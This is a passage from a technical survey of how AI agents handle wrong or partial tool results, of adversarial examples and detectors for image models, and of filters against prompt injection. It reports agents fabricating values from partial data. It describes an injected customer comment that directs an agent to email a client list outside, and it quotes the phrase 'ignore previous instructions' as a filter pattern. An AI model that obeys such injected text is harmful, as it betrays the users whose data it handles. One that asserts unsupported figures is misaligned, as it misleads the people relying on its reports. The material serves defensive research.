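The models' internal activations also differ between true and false results. A simple classifier trained on the activations of three open models, using only runs in which the model had accepted the code result, separated true results from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.993. A gate could in principle use this signal, but the classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of corruption, and a real fault may look different. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with false results made the models adopt fewer false results, but improved accuracy much less, because the models often gave another wrong answer or none.

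### Verification prompts and reliability labels

Prompting is the easiest way to change how an agent handles a result that looks wrong. Yang and colleagues tested three prompts on six of the models. The verification prompt told the agent to make one substantially different check, rather than repeat the same call, when a result conflicted with its background knowledge or with something it could work out. Adoption of wrong results fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for summaries and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code. Accuracy with correct results stayed about the same or rose slightly.

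Prompting agents to compare every result with their prior knowledge reduced adoption further for search and summaries, to 67.6% and 29.3%, but also made them reject good results. When search results were correct, average accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Prompting agents instead to disclose conflicts had little effect on adoption.

The verification prompt might work better outside this experiment, because the researchers corrupted every call. A second search returned more pages supporting the same wrong answer, and a second program's output was off by the same factor. An agent could still have detected the code fault by running a calculation with a known result. If the factor is 1.3, a program that should output 2 outputs 2.6.

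Tool providers can also attach a reliability label to each result. With an instruction to consider the labels, search results marked "Low" had an adoption rate of 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for those marked "High" and 75.4% for unlabeled results. Without the instruction, none of the labels had a clear effect. Because labels change adoption so little, a developer who knows that a source is unreliable should probably remove its results in code before the model reads them.

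### Partial data and fabrication

These tests deliberately substituted false results, but real tools more often fail by returning an error or only part of the data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, and made the tools fail in nine ways. Four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) worked on 30 multi-step tasks, each with another route to the answer.

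Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%. In 37.1% they failed honestly, for instance by reporting that the data was unavailable. In the other 17.3% they fabricated, which Kaynar and colleagues define as asserting a wrong or unsupported value.

The agents' behavior depended heavily on the type of fault. When the tool returned partial data, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, they fabricated in 15.3% and failed honestly in 78.1%. When a service required a login, they fabricated in 13.2% and failed honestly in 53.4%.

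An agent can mistake half a table for the whole one because the rows it receives can still be summed, whereas a permission error contains nothing it could mistake for data. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the true total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this error, since the agent invented nothing and added correctly, but treated the partial table as complete.

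The evidence doesn't fit another possible explanation, that agents retry a failing call until they give up and then make something up. When a tool kept returning visible errors, agents that retried the same call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. When the data was partial or garbled, the agents repeated the call no more than once in 91% of runs, and most of them accepted the first result they got.

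Because different faults affect different tools and tasks, Kaynar and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the payload, the content of the tool's reply. They used the same 27 tasks and planted the fault at the same point each time:

| Reply | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
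| Data unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The agents found the right answer more often when the tool refused to return any data than when it returned half of it, presumably because a refusal led them to try another approach. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a refusal. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were closer, at 37% and 33%. A tool that can't deliver all the rows should therefore return an error instead of the rows it has.

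Kaynar and colleagues found that writing out their reasoning before acting gave agents some protection. Without this step, fabrication from partial data rose from 38% to 52%. Kraishan, however, found that reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, since Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same models worked, while Kraishan compared separate variants. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, an instruction never to invent values reduced overall fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. It didn't help with partial data, where the rate was 40%, since an agent that thinks it has all the data has no reason to apply the instruction.

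### Checking the answer against tool outputs

Software can also inspect the final answer before anyone uses it. Kaynar and colleagues first had a language model judge whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones. They replaced it with a series of checks, most of them in ordinary code:

1. Extract the main values from the answer and look for them in the tool outputs. If none appears, reject the answer.
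2. If the answer contains no value to check, ask the agent to restate its result.
3. If the answer is a sum, average or count, recompute it from the rows the agent retrieved, and reject a mismatch. This has to happen before the first check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. Ask a language model only whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

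A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent may revise it once.

Suppose the sales agent retrieves all 40 stores, whose April revenues total $520,000, but writes $560,000. The recomputation gives $520,000, so the software rejects the answer. If the tool instead returns only 20 stores, with a total of $270,000, and the agent writes $270,000, the recomputation matches and the answer passes.

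The full system also had a supervisor model, stronger than any of the agents, that reviewed each step after an error appeared. With both parts, the share of runs with correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. In runs with partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and it was 40.7% in a version without the fourth check. Partial data produces no error message, so the system never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with that fault.

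The checks compare the answer with the observations, so they can't detect that the observations are incomplete. The residual test for power grids has the same limit, because it passes any false readings that agree with one another. The completeness check described earlier is the right gate for truncated data.

When a tool result reports what the agent has just done, software can check the affected system directly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes an agent that records an invoice. A service may report success after writing only part of the record, and a test that checks only whether the record exists would then pass an invoice with no amount. The paper's software reads the database and checks that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. Someone has to write these conditions for every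 kind of task.

### When misleading evidence is worse than none

Even if bad results reduce an agent's accuracy, the agent might still do better with the tool than without it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only whether the agent's searches returned true evidence, misleading passages from the wrong pages, or no evidence. The agent's instructions, available actions and step limit stayed the same.

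The experiments used Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which all date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models. One test was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages. Answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The average HotpotQA scores were as follows.

| Model | Misleading evidence | No evidence | True evidence |
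|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 22.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.3 | 11.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 39.1 |

Every model did worse with misleading evidence than with none. Qwen2.5-7B still scored only 9.5 when the wrong passages were on a closely related topic. It also solved 83% of a set of maths problems with a working calculator, 52% in the fallback condition and 14% when the calculator returned wrong results. But a single bad result did limited damage, as the model scored 39.1 on HotpotQA when only the first search was misleading and later ones returned true evidence.

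GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when the evidence was misleading, so in many runs it was probably still searching when it should have answered from memory. These low scores therefore don't all come from agents that believed something false. Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when its first step contained more hedging words, which suggests that a gate shouldn't treat hedging as a sign that the agent is being careful.

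### What the agent can do without the tool

Once a gate rejects a result, the agent has to rely on whatever information it has left. Zhang and colleagues tested a gate that ran each search twice and accepted the result only if the two copies shared at least half of their words. With 70% of results corrupted, the gate accepted 106 of 1,279, none of them false. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by only 5.9 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 4.8.

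The gate also rejected many true results. If each copy independently has a 30% chance of being true, both are true 9% of the time, which is close to the 8% that the gate accepted. The gate would then reject 70% of true results because the second copy was false.

The gate's effect seemed to depend on how much the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 60 of the 300 questions without evidence, and the gate raised its success rate on those by 50 percentage points. On the other 240, its success rate fell by about 5 points. That drop could be due to chance, and the pattern was less clear at lower corruption rates, so the researchers treat it as suggestive. The pattern fits Llama-3.1-8B's result, since that model can answer almost none of the questions without evidence and has little to gain when a gate removes false results.

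The table also gives a rough idea of how reliable a tool must be to be worth using. Let T, F and N be the scores with true, false and no evidence, and let q be the share of runs in which the evidence is true. Using the tool is better on average if

qT + (1 − q)F > N

which rearranges to

q > (N − F) / (T − F)

For GPT-4o the threshold is (52.7 − 2.8) / (65.8 − 2.8), or about 79%. For Qwen2.5-7B it is 44%, and for Llama-3.1-8B only 7%. A model with more knowledge of its own needs a more reliable tool. The calculation treats all the evidence in a run as either true or false, so it is only a guide.

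### How far trust in tools is reasonable

The main argument against treating a high adoption rate as a fault is that tools exist to supply what the model doesn't know. The sales agent, for example, can't report last month's revenue without the database. Yang and colleagues accept that adoption alone doesn't prove overreliance.

The models adopted false claims more often when their own knowledge was more likely to be out of date, which looks sensible. They adopted 60% of false search answers about facts that never change and 77% about facts that change quickly. With summaries, they adopted 24% of false claims about papers published before their training data ended and 55% about later papers. An agent that relied on its memory instead of the search results would do badly on recent news, as the drop in accuracy with the comparison prompt suggests.

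Even the override rate makes the agents look a little worse than they are, because it counts only questions on which the model's memory was right. When a search result names a different chancellor from the one the model remembers, it is usually because the chancellor has changed, so deferring to the search is the right policy even though it sometimes fails.

This defence doesn't cover facts that can't change, for which the override rate was still 54%. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading false search results. The defence also doesn't excuse the missing warnings. An agent can use a tool's result and still say that it conflicts with what the agent expected, so that the reader can decide whether to check.

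When the agent can't know a fact, it matters how much harm a wrong report would do. The formula above gives no credit for admitting ignorance, but a manager would usually prefer "I could not confirm this figure" to a wrong figure. Chow's rule applies here, but the model can't estimate the probability of an error from the figure alone and needs other information, such as the row count or how often that tool has been wrong before.

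### Training with unreliable tools

Developers can also train models on bad tool results. Yang and colleagues tried several common methods on three open models and found small gains. The most consistent method trained models to prefer answers that resisted a false result over answers that adopted it, which reduced adoption by 1 to 5 percentage points. Training models to imitate successful runs, including some that resisted false results, raised adoption by about 10 points in GPT-OSS-20B and lowered its accuracy with correct results by 9 points.

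Training in simulation with many kinds of fault has given larger gains. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents on unclear user requests and on tool results that were missing, truncated, misleading or padded with irrelevant detail. On food-delivery tasks with such faults, Qwen3-8B succeeded 11.75% of the time before training, 16.0% after ordinary training and 21.5% after training with faults. It also did slightly better on tasks without faults, at 22.25% compared with 21.25%. Chen, Cai and colleagues kept at least half of the practice runs free of faults and increased the difficulty gradually. When they put faults in every run, success on the faulty tasks was 13.25%, below the 16.0% from ordinary training.

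*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a method that needs fewer resources, which is adding notes to the agent's prompt. The notes list which tools can replace one another, when to retry, and how often agents have recovered from each kind of error. On shopping-support tasks, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters succeeded 64.3% of the time with working tools. It succeeded 20.1% of the time when each call had about a 40% chance of a fault, with a limit on the number of faults per task. With these faults, training raised the success rate to 26.4%, the notes alone raised it to 36.9%, and both together raised it to 40.8%.

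Both sets of experiments mix explicit errors with silent ones and measure whether the agent finishes the task. An agent can therefore score higher by handling timeouts better, even if it is no better at noticing a false number. Six of the nine faults in *Bench2Robust* are explicit, and the notes gave their largest gains on several of those. Training added more for false facts, as well as for login errors and changed schemas, so it may help with silent faults in a way that written advice does not.

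## Small perturbations designed to deceive a model and its detector

In the experiments on unreliable tools, researchers picked the faults in advance, such as a missing row or a number 30% too high. An attacker can instead look for the change that does the most damage and still passes every check. If the input is an image, that change can be too small for a person to see.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. To make "slightly" precise, researchers usually limit the size of the alteration. Let x be an image, y its correct label and f a classifier. The altered image x + δ is a norm-bounded adversarial example if

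f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10 images, the usual L∞ limit is 8/255, so each colour value may change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Researchers can't try every change, so they run several strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed. They describe an ordinary network that classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0%.

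### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses a linear model to show how this can happen. Suppose the drone's software judges a landing pad from 10,000 pixel values, all between 0.1 and 0.9. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results, and treats the pad as clear if the total is above 0. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.01, and each change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by

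10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

An obstructed pad with a score of −0.5 now scores 0.5, so the drone lands. But a pixel that was 0.50 is now 0.49 or 0.51, so a range check accepts every value. If about half the weights are positive, the average brightness hardly changes either. The effect grows with the number of inputs. With 100 pixels and weights of the same size, the score would move by only 0.01.

Real networks aren't linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. The example therefore only partly explains how invisible changes add up. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation, in which the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, while natural pictures of that class vary in only about 20.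 A set that spans nearly all the dimensions passes close to every picture in the space. As this explanation predicts, the more robust of the 18 networks they tested had lower-dimensional sets, though the correlation doesn't establish which causes which.

### Random noise and the worst case

Engineers often test a network by adding random noise to its inputs. In the linear example, suppose every pixel again changes by 0.01 but in a random direction. Most of the effects cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the standard deviation of the change in the score is

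0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01

A 0.5 change in the score is 50 standard deviations, so an engineer could run a billion of these tests without seeing one error. An attacker could cause that change by altering each pixel by 0.005.

A network with 10,000 inputs that withstands random noise with an L2 norm of 50 may fail under a change with a norm of 0.5 chosen to fool it. This factor of 100 is the square root of the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the relation for linear classifiers with random weights and reports that similar bounds accurately predict the behaviour of deep image networks. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the theory to nonlinear classifiers. Testing with random noise is still useful for a drone with a grainy camera, because the camera produces that kind of error.

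### Adding a detector

If engineers add a detector, an attacker must make the classifier get the image wrong and also make the detector accept it. That is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but often only slightly. Suppose the detector in the linear example computes its own weighted sum of the pixels and rejects the image if that sum is unusual. The attacker can avoid rejection by keeping the sum constant, which rules out only one of 10,000 independent directions of change. The false meter readings in the power-grid example pass the residual test for a similar reason, since any change of the form Hc leaves the residual unchanged.

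In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors and defeated all of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Ten failures don't show that the eleventh detector will fail. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for doubt, by proving that anyone who has a robust detector can also construct a robust classifier. The proof needs two definitions:

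- A detector is robust at distance ε for an image x if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every image within ε of x, either gives that label or rejects the image.
- A classifier is robust at distance ε/2 for x if it gives the correct label to every image within ε/2 of x. It has no option to reject.

Suppose an attacker has altered x by at most ε/2 to produce an image z. The new classifier first runs the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, the classifier uses its label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image. The argument that this label is correct has three steps:

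1. The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x.
2. Whatever image it finds is within ε of x. The image is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x.
3. The detector gives the correct label to every image that it accepts within ε of x, so the label is right.

The third step also covers the case where the detector accepts z directly. So if the detector is robust for 90% of images at distance ε, the classifier is robust for at least 90% at distance ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

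Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search about 10^2,931 images for each CIFAR-10 picture. With ε = 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4 steps in either direction, which gives nine possibilities for each of the picture's 3,072 values. The theorem is still useful for checking published results, because a claim about detection at distance ε implies a claim about classification at ε/2, and researchers have much more experience of what is achievable in classification.

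Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies that a classifier could reach 75% at a distance of 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. The detector's reported accuracy was probably wrong, rather than a sign of an unreported breakthrough in classification, because most of the 14 evaluations used fixed attacks and did not consider an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the detector and designs the input to pass it.

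The theorem doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, or that detection is impossible. A detector can still cover twice the distance that a classifier can. A detector's results might also be correct even if they imply a record-breaking classifier, because the implied classifier uses an astronomical amount of computation. This would require computation alone to make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr considers that unlikely, since the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does.

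Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

### Attacks on agents that act over many steps

An attacker has many chances to deceive an agent, and some can do far more damage than others. For example, an attacker might alter the drone's camera frames enough to shift its height estimate by 0.5 m. This hardly matters at 60 m, but just above the pad it could make the drone cut its motors half a metre too early. If the camera records ten frames a second, an attacker who alters only the last five frames of a five-minute flight leaves 99.8% of the frames unchanged.

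*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalises this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the attacker gives the agent an altered observation ν(s), picked from a set of observations close to s. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. The usual model of an agent with imperfect sensors gives each observation a fixed probability, so it can describe noise but not an attacker who always picks the most harmful observation.

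If the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem with the goal of minimizing the agent's total reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang and Chen, 2021) shows that a worst-case attacker exists and that a learned approximation does much more harm than earlier attacks. Testing against a weaker attack can therefore overestimate an agent's robustness. The paper also reports that training agents alternately with such an attacker made them more robust, and that a policy with memory of past observations and actions could help further. A plausible reason is that a single altered frame may conflict with the frames before it.

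Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, are fragile even without an attacker. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven of these models kept only 50% to 65% of their normal success rate under disturbances such as distracting objects and dropped actions. Success in normal conditions was a poor guide to how the models ranked under disturbances. One model succeeded 95% of the time normally and 50% with disturbances, while another had rates of 94% and 58%.

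A patch optimised by an attacker can cause far more failures than an ordinary one. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the model OpenVLA failed 23.5% of simulated tasks in normal conditions and 39.5% when its view contained an ordinary patch. It failed every task when an attacker with full knowledge of the model had optimised the patch. Attackers without that knowledge still caused failure in 79% to 86% of cases. Testing only the ordinary patch would have shown an increase of 16 percentage points and so underestimated the risk from an attacker.

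The effect also occurs on real robots. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a printed patch 18 cm across cut a robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The patch stood in the workspace facing an overhead camera, which was the arm's only view. More cameras may limit the damage but don't remove it. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object visible to only one of several cameras still lowered success by 14.3% to 18.6%. It did more harm when seen by the robot's wrist cameras than by the overhead one, probably because the robot relies more on the close-up view.

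These patches are visible, so they aren't small changes as defined above. A person might notice one, but usually nobody is watching a delivery drone's camera feed.

### Adversarial training

The most successful practical defence is to train the network on altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as an optimisation problem with two levels. Let θ be the network's weights and L its error on an example. Training looks for the θ that minimises

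average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part finds the most harmful allowed change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those altered images. In practice the search is approximate. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that with the usual search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation.

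RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has tracked progress with a standard set of attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares its 186 robust models with ordinary ones. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best at the end of 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
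| Best in Bunzel's comparison | 93.6% | 75.3% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with a robust accuracy of about 74%. The record is therefore 74% or 75%, depending on the list. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the best model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 78.8% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 62.1%. An attacker can still change the answer on about a fifth of the images that these models would otherwise get right. By Tramèr's argument, a detector with a robust accuracy of 90% at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with a robust accuracy 15 points above the current record.

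Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. The best robust model is 5.9 percentage points behind the best ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points behind on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared models with the same or a similar architecture, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, but those averages include many older and weaker robust models. A drone operator would lose this accuracy on every flight, while attacks may be rare, so the defence is worthwhile only if an attack would be very damaging or fairly likely.

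Training larger networks on more data won't close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% with current methods, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the altered pictures, because some changes had made a picture look like something else and the original label no longer fitted. A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target, but the best networks still score about 15 points below people.

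### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because an untried attack might succeed. Randomised smoothing does give one. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change with an L2 norm below

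R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, provided p is above one half. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. This turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image towards that boundary by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations, and the probability of the original label falls to

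Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With the same numbers, a change of 0.6 lowers the probability from 99% to about 87%, and a change of 1.16 lowers it to 50%, at which point the predicted label could change. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to very large ones. No larger radius can be proved from p alone.

The software has to estimate p by sampling. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, it needs about 690 noisy copies that all get the same label. A drone that processes ten frames a second would have to run the network about 6,900 times a second.

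A radius of 1.16 covers the attack in the linear example, because changing 10,000 values by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. An ordinary colour image for an ImageNet network has 150,528 values, so the same change to each gives a norm of 3.9, well outside the radius. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but also makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers were right and provably stable on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but on only 12% at a radius of 3. The network used for the larger radius classified 44% of unaltered images correctly.

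Removing the noise before classification greatly improves the guarantees. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a ready-made denoising model in front of a standard classifier and reached 71% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The denoiser's output differs slightly from real photographs, which causes covariate shift for the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that training the classifier to handle this shift significantly improved the guarantees.

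*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and is nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 (measured as the sum of the absolute changes), compared with 29% for the best earlier method in its comparison. However, the calculation treats the network as linear near each image, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is. An improvement this large deserves the same scrutiny as the detection results that Tramèr examined.

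### Limits of a guarantee based on distance

A certificate of this kind guarantees that the answer stays the same for every image within R of the one the software received, but not that the answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that an image an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, which then guarantees a stable wrong answer. A classifier that labelled every landing pad "clear" would get a certificate for every image. A gate therefore can't accept an image just because it has a large certified radius. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate, which a gate could treat as a reason to reject. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, since an attacker can use them to narrow the search for adversarial examples.

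Distance is also a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. If a picture has black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1. With 10,000 pixels, the L2 norm of that change is 100, although the picture looks the same. Small rotations and shifts, which happen on every flight, therefore usually fall outside the guarantee.

Patches fall outside it as well. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels in a colour image covers 7,500 values, and if they typically change by 0.5, the norm is about 43. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to patches either, because the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For the drone, a pattern painted on the landing pad is a more practical attack than an invisible change to every pixel, which would require access to the camera's data. The paint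 should have little effect on a lidar that measures the distance to the pad, so comparing the lidar's height estimate with the camera's may protect against this attack better than a certificate for the camera network.

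## Filtering hostile instructions in text that agents read

An attacker can deceive a language-model agent with readable text, such as the customer comment that tells the sales agent to email the client list to an outside address. If the agent treats this indirect prompt injection as part of its task, it will send the list even though the manager never asked it to. An injected instruction can change the agent's task, whereas a false revenue figure gives it a wrong fact to reason from.

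The comment passes a schema check because it is a valid string, and it would be a legitimate request if the manager had typed it. The problem is who is giving the instruction, which the format doesn't show. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model processes its instructions, the user's question and the tool results as one sequence of text. Developers put markers between the parts, but nothing forces the model to follow instructions from only some of them.

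SQL injection was a similar problem in databases. A program pasted a visitor's text into a database command, and the database executed part of it. The fix was to send the command's structure first and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never have as complete a fix, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

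Injections already appear on public web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google scanned an archive of the web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Other injections were pranks or harmless requests. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

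### Pattern rules and small classifiers

The filter that needs the least compute, almost none, is a list of patterns. Ordinary code between the parser and the model searches the text of a tool result for fixed phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and returns a match or no match. Forcepoint used phrases like this to find injections on the web. The filter misses requests that are worded differently, and it flags a security newsletter that quotes a phrase as a warning. Both error rates depend on the text an agent normally reads, so engineers have to measure them on their own data. The filter has to search the text as the model will receive it, including any parts of a web page that a human visitor wouldn't see.

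A small classifier, trained on examples of injections and ordinary text, scores each passage, and the software removes passages that score above a limit. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three such classifiers: PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI. They split every tool result into sentences, scored each one, and deleted the flagged sentences before the agent read the rest. This takes one pass through a small network per sentence.

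These classifiers can make many mistakes. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested ProtectAI's classifier on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. The classifier wrongly flagged 28.4% of the clean tool results and missed 22.0% of the contaminated ones. Another trained detector, DataSentinel, wrongly flagged only 0.1% but missed 48.8%. If 1 customer comment in 1,000 is hostile, a classifier with ProtectAI's error rates would flag about 285 of every 1,000 comments, and only 1 in 365 flagged comments would be hostile.

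Deleting flagged text can do more harm than the attacks. Under attack, the agents completed 29.7% of their tasks with ProtectAI's classifier and 64.3% with no defence. Business text is full of harmless instructions, such as "please send the invoice by Friday", and an agent may need them to do its job.

### A second model that removes suspect text

PromptArmor, the system that Shi and colleagues developed, uses a general-purpose language model as a guard. It sits between the tool and the agent and works in three steps:

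1. The guard model receives the tool result and decides whether it contains an injected instruction.
2. If it does, the guard model copies out the suspect words.
3. Ordinary code finds those words in the tool result, deletes them and passes the rest to the agent.

The guard's copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the code allows any characters between the words. This makes the match more reliable, but the code may then also delete harmless text between the words.

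With no defence, attacks on an agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded for 54.5% of the combinations of user task and attacker goal. PromptArmor's results depended on the guard model:

| Guard model | Clean results flagged | Contaminated results missed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

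If 1 in 1,000 comments were hostile, about 6 in 10 of the GPT-4o guard's flags would be correct, a far higher share than for the small classifier.

The guard has to be fairly capable. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean results when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it missed 75.7% of the contaminated ones. The version with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors either way. For weaker models, the wording of the guard's instructions also matters. Adding a definition of prompt injection to GPT-3.5's instructions cut the share of contaminated results it missed from 60.2% to 15.7%, but raised false flags from 0.06% to 11.2%.

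The agent has to wait for this extra model call after each tool result. If the guard is as large as the agent's model, the operator pays to process every tool result at least twice. The guard also reads the hostile text, so an attacker can try to mislead it too.

### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

All the error rates above come from attacks written before the test. If a hundred test injections share a few phrases, a filter can catch all of them by recognising those phrases, so a score of 100% is little evidence that it would catch an injection worded differently. Detectors of altered images looked strong for the same reason until researchers designed attacks specifically to evade them.

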